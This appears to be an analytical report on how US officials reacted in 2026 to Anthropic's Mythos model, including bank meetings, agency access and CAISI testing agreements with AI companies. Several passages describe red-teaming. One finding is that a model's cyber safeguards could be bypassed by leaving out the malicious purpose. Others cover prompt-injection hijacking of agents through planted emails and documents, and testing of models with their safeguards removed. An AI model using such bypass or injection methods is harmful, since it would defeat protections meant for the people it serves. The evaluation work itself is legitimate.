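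On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several of the largest American banks to the Treasury, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The two officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which was already a partner in Project Glasswing, could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes the meeting from unnamed sources.

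Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News on 10 April, though his account was calmer than the headlines. The bankers "were in town for meetings that day", he said, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), and Bessent had brought them over to go through the cyber risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that many had come to Washington for an industry meeting, although Bessent and Powell arranged theirs at short notice. But Hassett also spoke of "a sense of urgency" about the subject.

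Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. It may have made that decision and then given officials some assurance about it, but no public document shows such an agreement.

Powell's presence is probably the most telling detail, because the Federal Reserve makes its decisions independently of the White House and had no part in the quarrel with Anthropic. Some of Bloomberg's sources took his attendance as a sign that the concern was the stability of the whole financial system. Regulators class every bank at the meeting as systemically important, meaning its failure could damage the others. Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders about Mythos the same week.

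According to *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a Bloomberg report of 17 April in the Miami Herald, Bessent and Powell had urged the banks to use Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing it by then. If the report is right, the Treasury was recommending a product from a company the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

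### Why the alarm began with banks and infrastructure

The departments' responsibilities partly explain their reactions. The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial system and the Energy Department for that of the electric grid, so both wanted to know where companies were exposed. An unnamed administration official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the Energy Department did not care about the Pentagon's argument with Anthropic because it was "worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid".

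Banks, hospitals and water companies also run much of the same software. They use the same operating systems and browsers, and the programs they write themselves often include open-source components that thousands of other organisations use. A flaw in one of these components affects all of those organisations at once. None of the examples Anthropic published on 7 April concerned a bank's own software, but Bloomberg noted that one was a browser attack that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

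Repairing shared software is slow because the developer has to write the repair, and then every organisation that uses the software has to test and install it without breaking anything else. This is hardest for computers that control physical equipment. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks explained in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that updating the technology that runs a cargo ship or a mobile phone mast is harder than updating a laptop. Water and gas suppliers often have little money for such work and were already behind on it.

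AI speeds up attackers much more than defenders. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the time for finding and fixing flaws would fall from days, months or years to "seconds, minutes and hours", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. He also saw a "real opportunity" to repair many of the internet's hidden flaws. But organisations would have to install the repairs, and a bank with decades-old systems cannot do that as quickly as a model can find the flaws.

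Infrastructure was under threat even without Mythos. In the week of the announcement, CISA publicly warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking American water and energy companies through internet-connected control systems.

Officials also had reason to think they had only months to prepare. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, said at a conference in mid-April that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems "in a few months" and Chinese developers to offer open-weight models with the same abilities a year to a year and a half after that (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot cut off a criminal who misuses it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was more pessimistic, telling Platformer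 that open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding flaws in about six months.

The two forecasts differ widely, and Clark's came from a company that wanted people to take its warnings seriously. But banks and power companies need many months for large repairs, so even the slower forecast gave officials a reason to warn them immediately, while access to the strongest model was still limited. GPT-5.5 soon showed that Clark's forecast for the other companies was too cautious.

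### Who was in charge

CISA would normally have coordinated between the software companies and the organisations that run infrastructure, but in April it was in poor shape to do so. It had lost more than a third of its staff, the administration had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its next budget, and the president's nominee to lead it had waited more than a year for Senate approval. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress in mid-April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA had no access to Mythos, even though Anthropic had briefed it and other agencies were using the model.

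The White House took over the response. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross was leading it. He runs the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy. Cairncross said publicly on 15 April that his office and others were in touch with AI and technology companies about Project Glasswing, according to Nextgov's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026).

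Four current officials and five people from industry anonymously told Politico they feared that Cairncross was moving too slowly and lacked the expertise for such a technical problem (*National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort to wrangle hyper-advanced*, 2026). Dimon had separately complained to Bessent about the pace of the government's response. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, casts doubt on whether ONCD was leading the response at all.

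Bessent was at least as visible. He had questioned the technology companies, gathered the bankers and taken part in the talks with Anthropic, and his department wanted to use the model itself. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, warned in Axios that meetings achieve little unless agencies such as CISA and NIST have people to turn them into policy. CAISI, which is part of NIST, was about to lose its director.

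### Agencies seek access

By 14 April the Treasury wanted to use Mythos on its own computers. Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to get access within days so that his staff could look for flaws, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed source. He had also told the department's security team to prepare for threats from powerful AI systems.

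An email sent the same day is stronger evidence, because Bloomberg read it. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent it to technology officials across the cabinet departments, including the Defense Department, under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* quotes him as saying that OMB wanted safeguards in place "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He promised more information within weeks but did not promise access.

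Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two federal courts. Judge Lin had blocked the government-wide ban on the company in March. In the week Anthropic announced Mythos, however, an appeals court declined for the time being to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company. As a result, by mid-April Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government.

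Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went to the White House on 17 April for a meeting that both sides publicly confirmed. The White House called it "productive and constructive" and said they had discussed working together and balancing innovation with safety. Unnamed sources identified Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the main participants on the government's side. When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he answered, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may not have followed the matter closely, or may not have wanted to acknowledge a reconciliation with a company he had denounced in February.

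Two days later Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, was already using Mythos Preview. The department's leaders were arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Axios cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said the model was spreading more widely in the department. The NSA did not respond, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The Wall Street Journal later listed the NSA among the model's users, which makes Axios's report more credible.

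Nobody has said publicly what the NSA did with the model. Most organisations with access were scanning their own networks for flaws, but an intelligence agency also breaks into other people's networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that if the government exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, it must also be able to defend American infrastructure against the same flaw.

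### Outsiders get in

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos depended on only trusted users having access. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. It also reported that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) added that one member had a link to an Anthropic contractor.

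Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The episode seems to have done no direct damage, but it shows that a hobbyist group could get past the restrictions within hours. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have tried harder and kept its access secret.

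White House officials soon told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, according to one unnamed official cited by Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. About 50 organisations had it at the time. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, mentions concerns about both security and computing power. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and feared that more customers would slow the service for the government.

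Anthropic publicly denied this. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and talks with the government about additional users were continuing. By the end of April, officials who had been removing Anthropic's products in March were trying to secure access to Mythos.

### CAISI changes directors

Despite the thaw, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was out as director of CAISI by Thursday 23 April, having started that Monday. The White House pushed him out because of his time at Anthropic, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

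The Commerce Department confirmed the change but not the reason. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell describes Burns as still in the process of joining, whereas the Post reports that he had already started work. Both could be true of someone in his first week, but the two accounts disagree about whether the White House or the Commerce Department made the decision.

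A department spokesman said on the record that Chris Fall was the new director. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit technical research organisation. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office, according to MeriTalk. He had not come from a company that builds frontier models.

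CAISI tests the products of competing companies, and they might reasonably have objected to giving an unreleased model to Burns, who had just left a rival. But that argument would exclude most people who understand frontier models from the inside, and the Commerce Department presumably knew his background when it chose him. The change also put a new director in charge of CAISI less than two weeks before the May agreements were announced.

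### The doubters

Many officials and experts thought the alarm excessive, including some who wanted the government to act. Sacks, long one of Anthropic's most influential critics, said in the first days after the announcement that the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", but he also complained of the company's "history of scare tactics", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026). On his podcast he went a little further and called the cyber risk "more on the real side", because he thought a model that writes better code will also find more flaws and combine them into exploits. His concession is stronger evidence than praise from Anthropic's customers because he expected the company to exaggerate.

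A second administration official, unnamed, told Axios in mid-April that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to find "friendly ears in the government", and added, "They're succeeding." The official agreed that the government should evaluate every new model, and criticized Anthropic's motive without saying that Mythos was weak. Anthropic did benefit from the alarm, which restored access to the government that the company had lost in its dispute with the Pentagon.

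Stamos mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick", comparing it to announcing the atomic bomb in a cute cartoon, but he also told Platformer that Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". The technology investor Ramez Naam disagreed about the model itself, calling Mythos a "relatively normal" release in line with the existing trend.

Security experts raised a more practical objection in May. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes an experienced researcher with early access to Mythos, who said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years". The hard part, as the Glasswing partners also found, was dealing with the reports. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners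 and policymakers". Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said that most threats still involved no AI and that criminals could already carry out a ransomware attack in under an hour.

These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos would suddenly give criminals new abilities, but weaker reasons for officials to relax. If organisations already have more flaws than they can repair, a tool that finds more makes the backlog worse. The researcher with early access agreed that Mythos needed less skilled instructions than earlier models, which helps unskilled attackers as well as unskilled defenders.

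Other critics accepted that the model was powerful but objected to the secrecy. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, said in The New York Times' *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026) that hoarding such a tool does not solve "the real problem". Pavel Gurvich of the security company Tenzai complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's "very bold claims". His complaint also applies to the government, because officials had private briefings and, at the NSA, the model itself, but published none of the evidence that had alarmed them.

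The sceptics' case matters more for some policies than for others. Telling a bank to check its software does little harm even if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, but requiring companies to submit every new model for review would do much more. By the end of April the White House was discussing something like that requirement.

### Plans at the start of May

On 29 April Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's products again. The guidance would get around the supply chain designation and could undo OMB's earlier instruction to stop using the company. According to the sources, officials were holding "table reads" that week, in which they went through possible wording with companies from several industries. One source said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". The White House said that any policy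 would come from the president and that anything else was "pure speculation".

The Pentagon had not softened its position. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress on 30 April that Anthropic was run by an "ideological lunatic". The guidance might therefore have let the company work with civilian agencies without resolving the original dispute.

The Office of the National Cyber Director was separately planning a framework on AI security. In the last week of April it held two meetings, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with their trade groups. The framework would have the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). As described, it would not cover models sold only to private customers. It would also put the Pentagon,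 which was fighting Anthropic in court, in charge of testing Anthropic's models.

ONCD had begun the framework before Mythos became public, as one of the sources said. Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) supports this account, reporting that Cairncross had announced in February that his office was writing an AI security framework. Mythos may have sped up the work or changed its contents. It is not clear whether the testing requirement was already in the February version.

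The New York Times reported the most ambitious plan on 4 May, citing officials who knew about the discussions. The White House was considering an executive order that would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to decide how the government should oversee new AI models. The options included a formal government review before a model's release. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) adds that the plan followed Britain's approach, with officials checking that new models met safety standards.

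White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans the week before, according to the Times report as summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials favoured a system that gave the government first access to new models without the power to block their release. This would have been close to what CAISI was already doing with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a review that could stop a release would have been new. Reports that the White House was considering "vetting" could refer to either system.

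The administration had not settled the question, and its proposals kept changing. Officials responsible for economic and technology policy worried about slowing the use of AI, while national security officials worried about a major attack. Some proposals resembled Biden's revoked order, which had required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. A White House official again called talk of executive orders "speculation".

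People at the leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid stricter measures. Sources involved in the talks thought an agreement could be weeks away at most.

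## What Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to on 5 May 2026

On 5 May the government published a five-paragraph announcement of the agreements, but not their text. The announcement later disappeared from the government's website. Microsoft published a longer statement. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* says the companies agreed to give the government early access to new models for security testing. That describes the purpose fairly, but the announcement is more cautious and does not specify what a company must do.

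### Testing before and after release

The firmest promise in the announcement is the government's: NIST wrote that CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". It could hardly do this unless the companies had agreed to hand over at least some unreleased models. But NIST did not say whether they would hand over every model, or how long before release. It also wrote that the agreements "enable" testing before release, which sounds more like permission than a duty.

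The agreements also allow testing after release. This is useful because developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and users find new ways around safeguards. UK AISI's two rounds of tests on Mythos Preview gave noticeably different results because the second used a newer version.

In a presentation on 27 March, before the May agreements, NIST (2026) listed the terms of CAISI's existing memoranda of understanding. CAISI had access to models before and after release, and it shared its results confidentially so that developers could improve their safeguards. The companies also waived their terms of service so that CAISI could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into answering requests they should refuse. An ordinary user who tried this might lose their account. The May agreements probably contain similar terms, since NIST said they build on the earlier partnerships, but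 NIST did not confirm this.

### Research and information-sharing

NIST did not explain what "targeted research" would involve. It was a little clearer about information-sharing, which it said would encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors.

The agreements are voluntary, so each company decides whether to fix a weakness that CAISI reports. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to expose their models' weaknesses, and it keeps working jailbreaks away from attackers. It also means customers might never find out that a company had ignored a warning.

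### Why testers want a model without its safeguards

A model's refusals can hide what it can do. Suppose testers give a model 100 hacking tasks. The public version refuses 70 and solves 24 of the other 30, so it scores 24% and looks weak. Counting only the tasks it attempted would give 80%, but that would overstate its ability if it had mostly refused the hard ones. The developer then supplies a copy without safeguards, which attempts all 100 tasks and solves 60. The testers could not have worked out that figure from the public version's results.

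Suppose a rival model has no safeguards and solves 40 of the same tasks. Testers who compared only the public versions would conclude that the rival was more dangerous, by 40 tasks to 24. But an attacker with a reliable jailbreak would get more help from the first model.

Testers also need the public version, because comparing the two runs shows how well the safeguards work. In this example, the safeguards stopped the model from completing 36 of the 60 tasks it could otherwise do.

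*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with limited or absent guardrails. They may have, but NIST's announcement does not establish this, because NIST wrote only that developers "frequently provide" such models. This describes an existing practice, presumably that of OpenAI and Anthropic, the only American developers with publicly announced agreements until that day.

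A copy without safeguards is also more dangerous than the version on sale if malicious people get hold of it. The announcement contains nothing about where CAISI keeps such copies, who can use them, or whether the developer runs them on its own servers and lets CAISI connect.

### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Some questions about weapons or foreign networks are secret, and an official who typed one into a model on a company's ordinary servers would disclose it. Testers can avoid this by running the model on a secure government network, or by asking it only harmless questions and privately comparing the answers with secret information. The announcement does not specify a method, and its wording does not require a company to install its model on a classified system.

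Testing a model in a classified setting is different from using it there. Reuters reported that, in the week before the announcement, the Pentagon had reached separate agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, to use their products on its classified networks.

The secret knowledge would come largely from other agencies, through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* wrongly describes the taskforce as new. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. By May 2026 it had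 participants from more than ten agencies.

Under the May announcement, evaluators from these agencies "may" take part in tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Here again, the announcement grants a permission and describes existing practice. This arrangement explains how a unit as small as CAISI could cover so many fields, since it could borrow specialists such as nuclear physicists from the Energy Department.

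Companies have some reason to be wary of this arrangement. According to NIST's March presentation, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". If a test showed that a model was good at attacking a certain kind of system, CAISI would take the result as a warning, but the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, might see it as an opportunity. The announcement doesn't limit what the agencies may do with the results.

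### A published evaluation

Almost none of the government's tests of unreleased American models are public, so CAISI's reports on Chinese models give the best view of its methods. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a detailed example. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation to test it. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

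CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers rather than Z.ai's online service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure it had set the model up correctly. The set-up can affect scores, which were 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

CAISI's main comparison covered nine tests. It included GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three American models: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (an Anthropic model on general sale). The table gives the percentage scores of GLM-5.2 and the American models on five of the tests.

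| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

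The models score nearly the same on the science questions but differ clearly on the hacking tests. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. Mythos Preview's 57.2% is therefore the share of all available milestones it reached, not the share of targets it took complete control of.

These figures also bear on the earlier dispute over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because they come from a government laboratory rather than Anthropic. Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher on the capture-the-flag challenges, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

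CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private, so developers cannot train on it, even by accident. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. On PortBench it was 19 points behind, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The wider gap shows why a government would want some tests of its own, though it does not prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public answers, because the two tests involve different kinds of work.

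To compare models over time, CAISI combined the results with those of older tests, using a statistical method called item response theory. It places models and tasks on one scale based on which models solve which tasks, so solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has a chance of about 91%.

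On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. A few months earlier, CAISI had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leaders (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

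In a separate test of its safeguards, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which it could work on for up to 300 turns. The safeguards seem to have reacted more to how a request was worded than to the work itself, so an attacker could get around them by leaving out the malicious purpose.

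The assessment also covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and files, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American models.

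The report has several limits. Other AI models graded many of the safeguard tests. The biology test measured whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently made things up could look dangerous. CAISI's results show only how easy it is to misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

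In the capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, but left the model-level ones, the refusals learned in training. The safeguards were therefore "reduced" rather than "removed", to use the May announcement's terms, so the scores may still understate what the models can do.

CAISI can also work faster. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model. On UK AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it did not gain complete control of any of the 41 targets, while the strongest models gained it on about 20 on average.

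The speed limited the testing. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the earlier assessment, so a gap of two or three points between models in these reports may not mean much.

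NIST's list of CAISI's work has a later item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

### What the companies said

Microsoft was the only one of the three companies to explain its agreement. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on "adversarial assessments", which test how a model behaves when someone misuses it or it fails in unexpected ways. Microsoft compared this with checking a car's airbags and brakes. Microsoft and NIST would develop shared datasets, methods and testing procedures that others could repeat.

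Microsoft said it involved the government because testing for national security risks needs expertise that only bodies like CAISI and UK AISI and their partner agencies have. It promised to apply what it learned to the design and testing of its products. Its statement mentions joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models, but not access before release or copies without safeguards. The statement does not contradict NIST, but someone who read only Microsoft's account would think the agreement was mainly about research.

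Microsoft's engineers know how models fail and can probably help CAISI write better tests. But letting a company help write tests for its own products is risky, because a developer that has seen a dataset can train a model to do well on it, deliberately or not. CAISI can reduce this risk by keeping some tests private, as it does with PortBench. Microsoft did not say in its statement whether CAISI would use the shared datasets to judge Microsoft's models.

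On the same day, Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI. Like the American agreement, it covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. It also covers how conversational AI affects people who use it in sensitive situations, a subject absent from Microsoft's description of its work with CAISI. That subject is closer to the broad idea of safety that the Trump administration had dropped from CAISI's name.

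Reuters reported that Google declined to comment and xAI did not immediately respond. This is not evidence that either company was reluctant or had weaker terms. But NIST described all three agreements together, so it is impossible to tell whether the companies signed the same text.

### The new terms for OpenAI and Anthropic

NIST did not name the partners whose older agreements it had renegotiated, but a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

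NIST did not say what had changed or when. The two policies it cited as reasons, Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, both direct CAISI towards national security testing. The original agreements covered AI safety research more generally, so the new versions are probably narrower. They may also include the provision for classified testing, but it is unclear whether NIST's sentence about it applies to all five companies or only the three new ones.

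Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might complicate any testing agreement with the Commerce Department. CAISI nevertheless seems to have kept its access. It tested Mythos Preview for the July assessment with the system-level safeguards off, which almost certainly required Anthropic's help.

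### What is not public

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or what it would do about a bad test result. NIST's list of CAISI's work, which runs into late 2026, does not include the agreements' text.

Without the texts of the agreements, it is unclear which models they cover. A company might have to submit only its largest new model, or every significant update as well. It might also have to submit models that it uses internally and never sells. The announcement mentions testing models before they are "publicly available", which may not cover a model like Mythos Preview that goes only to selected customers.

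The notice period is also unknown, and it would largely determine how good the tests could be. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to complete its assessment. Its Kimi K3 assessment came out within a week but covered much less. A company that gave CAISI a model three days before launch could truthfully say the government had tested it before release, but CAISI would have learned little and the company would have had no time to fix any problems.

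The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release or any penalty for a company that withholds a model, ignores a finding or pulls out. The agreements could contain such terms, but this is unlikely because CAISI had no legal authority to impose them and the announcement refers only to "voluntary" improvements. A company that left would still have risked annoying the White House and the government departments that buy its products, which may have been a stronger incentive than anything in the agreements.

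The results might still have legal consequences. The Action Plan encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and Claims Journal suggests that wider testing by CAISI could therefore lead to new enforcement of existing laws. For instance, a consumer protection agency might investigate a company that advertised a model as secure after CAISI had told it otherwise. But a regulator might never see the results if they are confidential, and companies would be less frank with CAISI if they expected it to pass everything on.

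### CAISI's resources and the 40 evaluations

The three new partners also meant more work for CAISI, which was already short of money. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI has fewer staff, including technical staff, than the big technology companies, and less access to the computing power that rigorous testing requires. She thought the partnerships could give CAISI more resources.

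Testing one model on The Last Ones could cost roughly $25,000. UK AISI gives a model ten attempts and allows 100 million tokens for each, and the estimate uses the price Glasswing participants paid for input to Mythos Preview, $25 per million tokens. CAISI could afford that from its budget of about $15 million, but it would have to repeat such tests for many models and in several fields, and pay specialists to design them and read the results.

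The announcement doesn't say who pays for the testing. If the companies provide free use of their models and some of their engineers' time, CAISI can do more with its budget, but it would then depend on them for the means to test their products. A company unhappy with CAISI's findings could become slower to help without breaking any agreement.

NIST cited the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed as evidence of its experience. If the count starts with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two a month, a respectable rate for a small office. Some evaluations covered advanced models still unreleased on 5 May, so at least one developer had given CAISI access before launch. Mythos Preview may have been among these models, but NIST did not name them.

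CAISI's 40 evaluations may cover fewer than 40 models, and some may have taken place after release. In the announcement, the figure follows a sentence about testing both before and after release, and NIST gave no breakdown. One model could account for several evaluations if CAISI counted hacking and biology tests separately, or counted each new version. An evaluation might be a few days of automated tests or several weeks of work by specialists.

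CAISI's published reports do little to settle this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 2025, and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a Moonshot model from November of that year, assess Chinese models, whose developers had not agreed to act on CAISI's findings. So do the later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations had led an American company to change a model or postpone its release.

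## Whether Mythos caused the agreements

NIST did not mention Mythos when it announced the agreements on 5 May, and neither did Microsoft in its own statement. Journalists linked Mythos to the agreements, but most did not say it caused them.

### What the press reported

Reuters linked the agreements more strongly to Mythos as it revised its story during the day. Soni's *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US government*, a Reuters version that the Miami Herald posted at 9:01 a.m., mentioned Mythos only as background, as one of several systems that had "created a stir globally". An hour later, Reuters had added that the agreement "underscores growing concern in Washington". In a later version, Reuters wrote that the companies agreed "as U.S. officials grow alarmed by the hacking capabilities" of Mythos.

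A reporter in Washington joined the byline of that later version, so the stronger wording may come from conversations with officials. But Reuters quoted nobody who made the link, and "as" can mean either "because" or "while". The same version also added that the deal "fulfills a pledge" the administration made in July 2025. The new reporting therefore strengthened both explanations, that the agreements were a response to the recent alarm and that they carried out an older policy.

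CNN wrote that the partnership "comes after" Mythos had pushed worries about cybersecurity to a tipping point, "helping prompt the White House to weigh a formal review process for AI". The phrase "helping prompt" refers to the White House review, a separate plan that was still under discussion. CNN said only that the agreements came later.

Bloomberg's story, as published by Claims Journal, describes the agreements as "being unveiled as Anthropic’s Mythos system rattles U.S. officials", which is a statement about timing. Bloomberg also reported that the administration's work on AI policy had "accelerated" since Mythos, but did not say this about the testing agreements specifically. UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) also makes only a general claim, that Mythos heightened some of the government's interest in AI and security.

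Other outlets explained the day's news without Mythos. Axios pointed to reports from the day before that the White House might start vetting new models. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) and Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, did the same. Engadget says CAISI's director, Chris Fall, made a remark to the Journal, but the remark matches NIST's announcement word for word, so it adds nothing about the government's motives.

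### Four possible effects

The strongest version of the claim that Mythos caused the agreements is that there would have been no agreements with these companies without it. Showing this would require evidence that CAISI was not talking to the companies before officials learned of the model, or that a company had turned CAISI down and then changed its mind.

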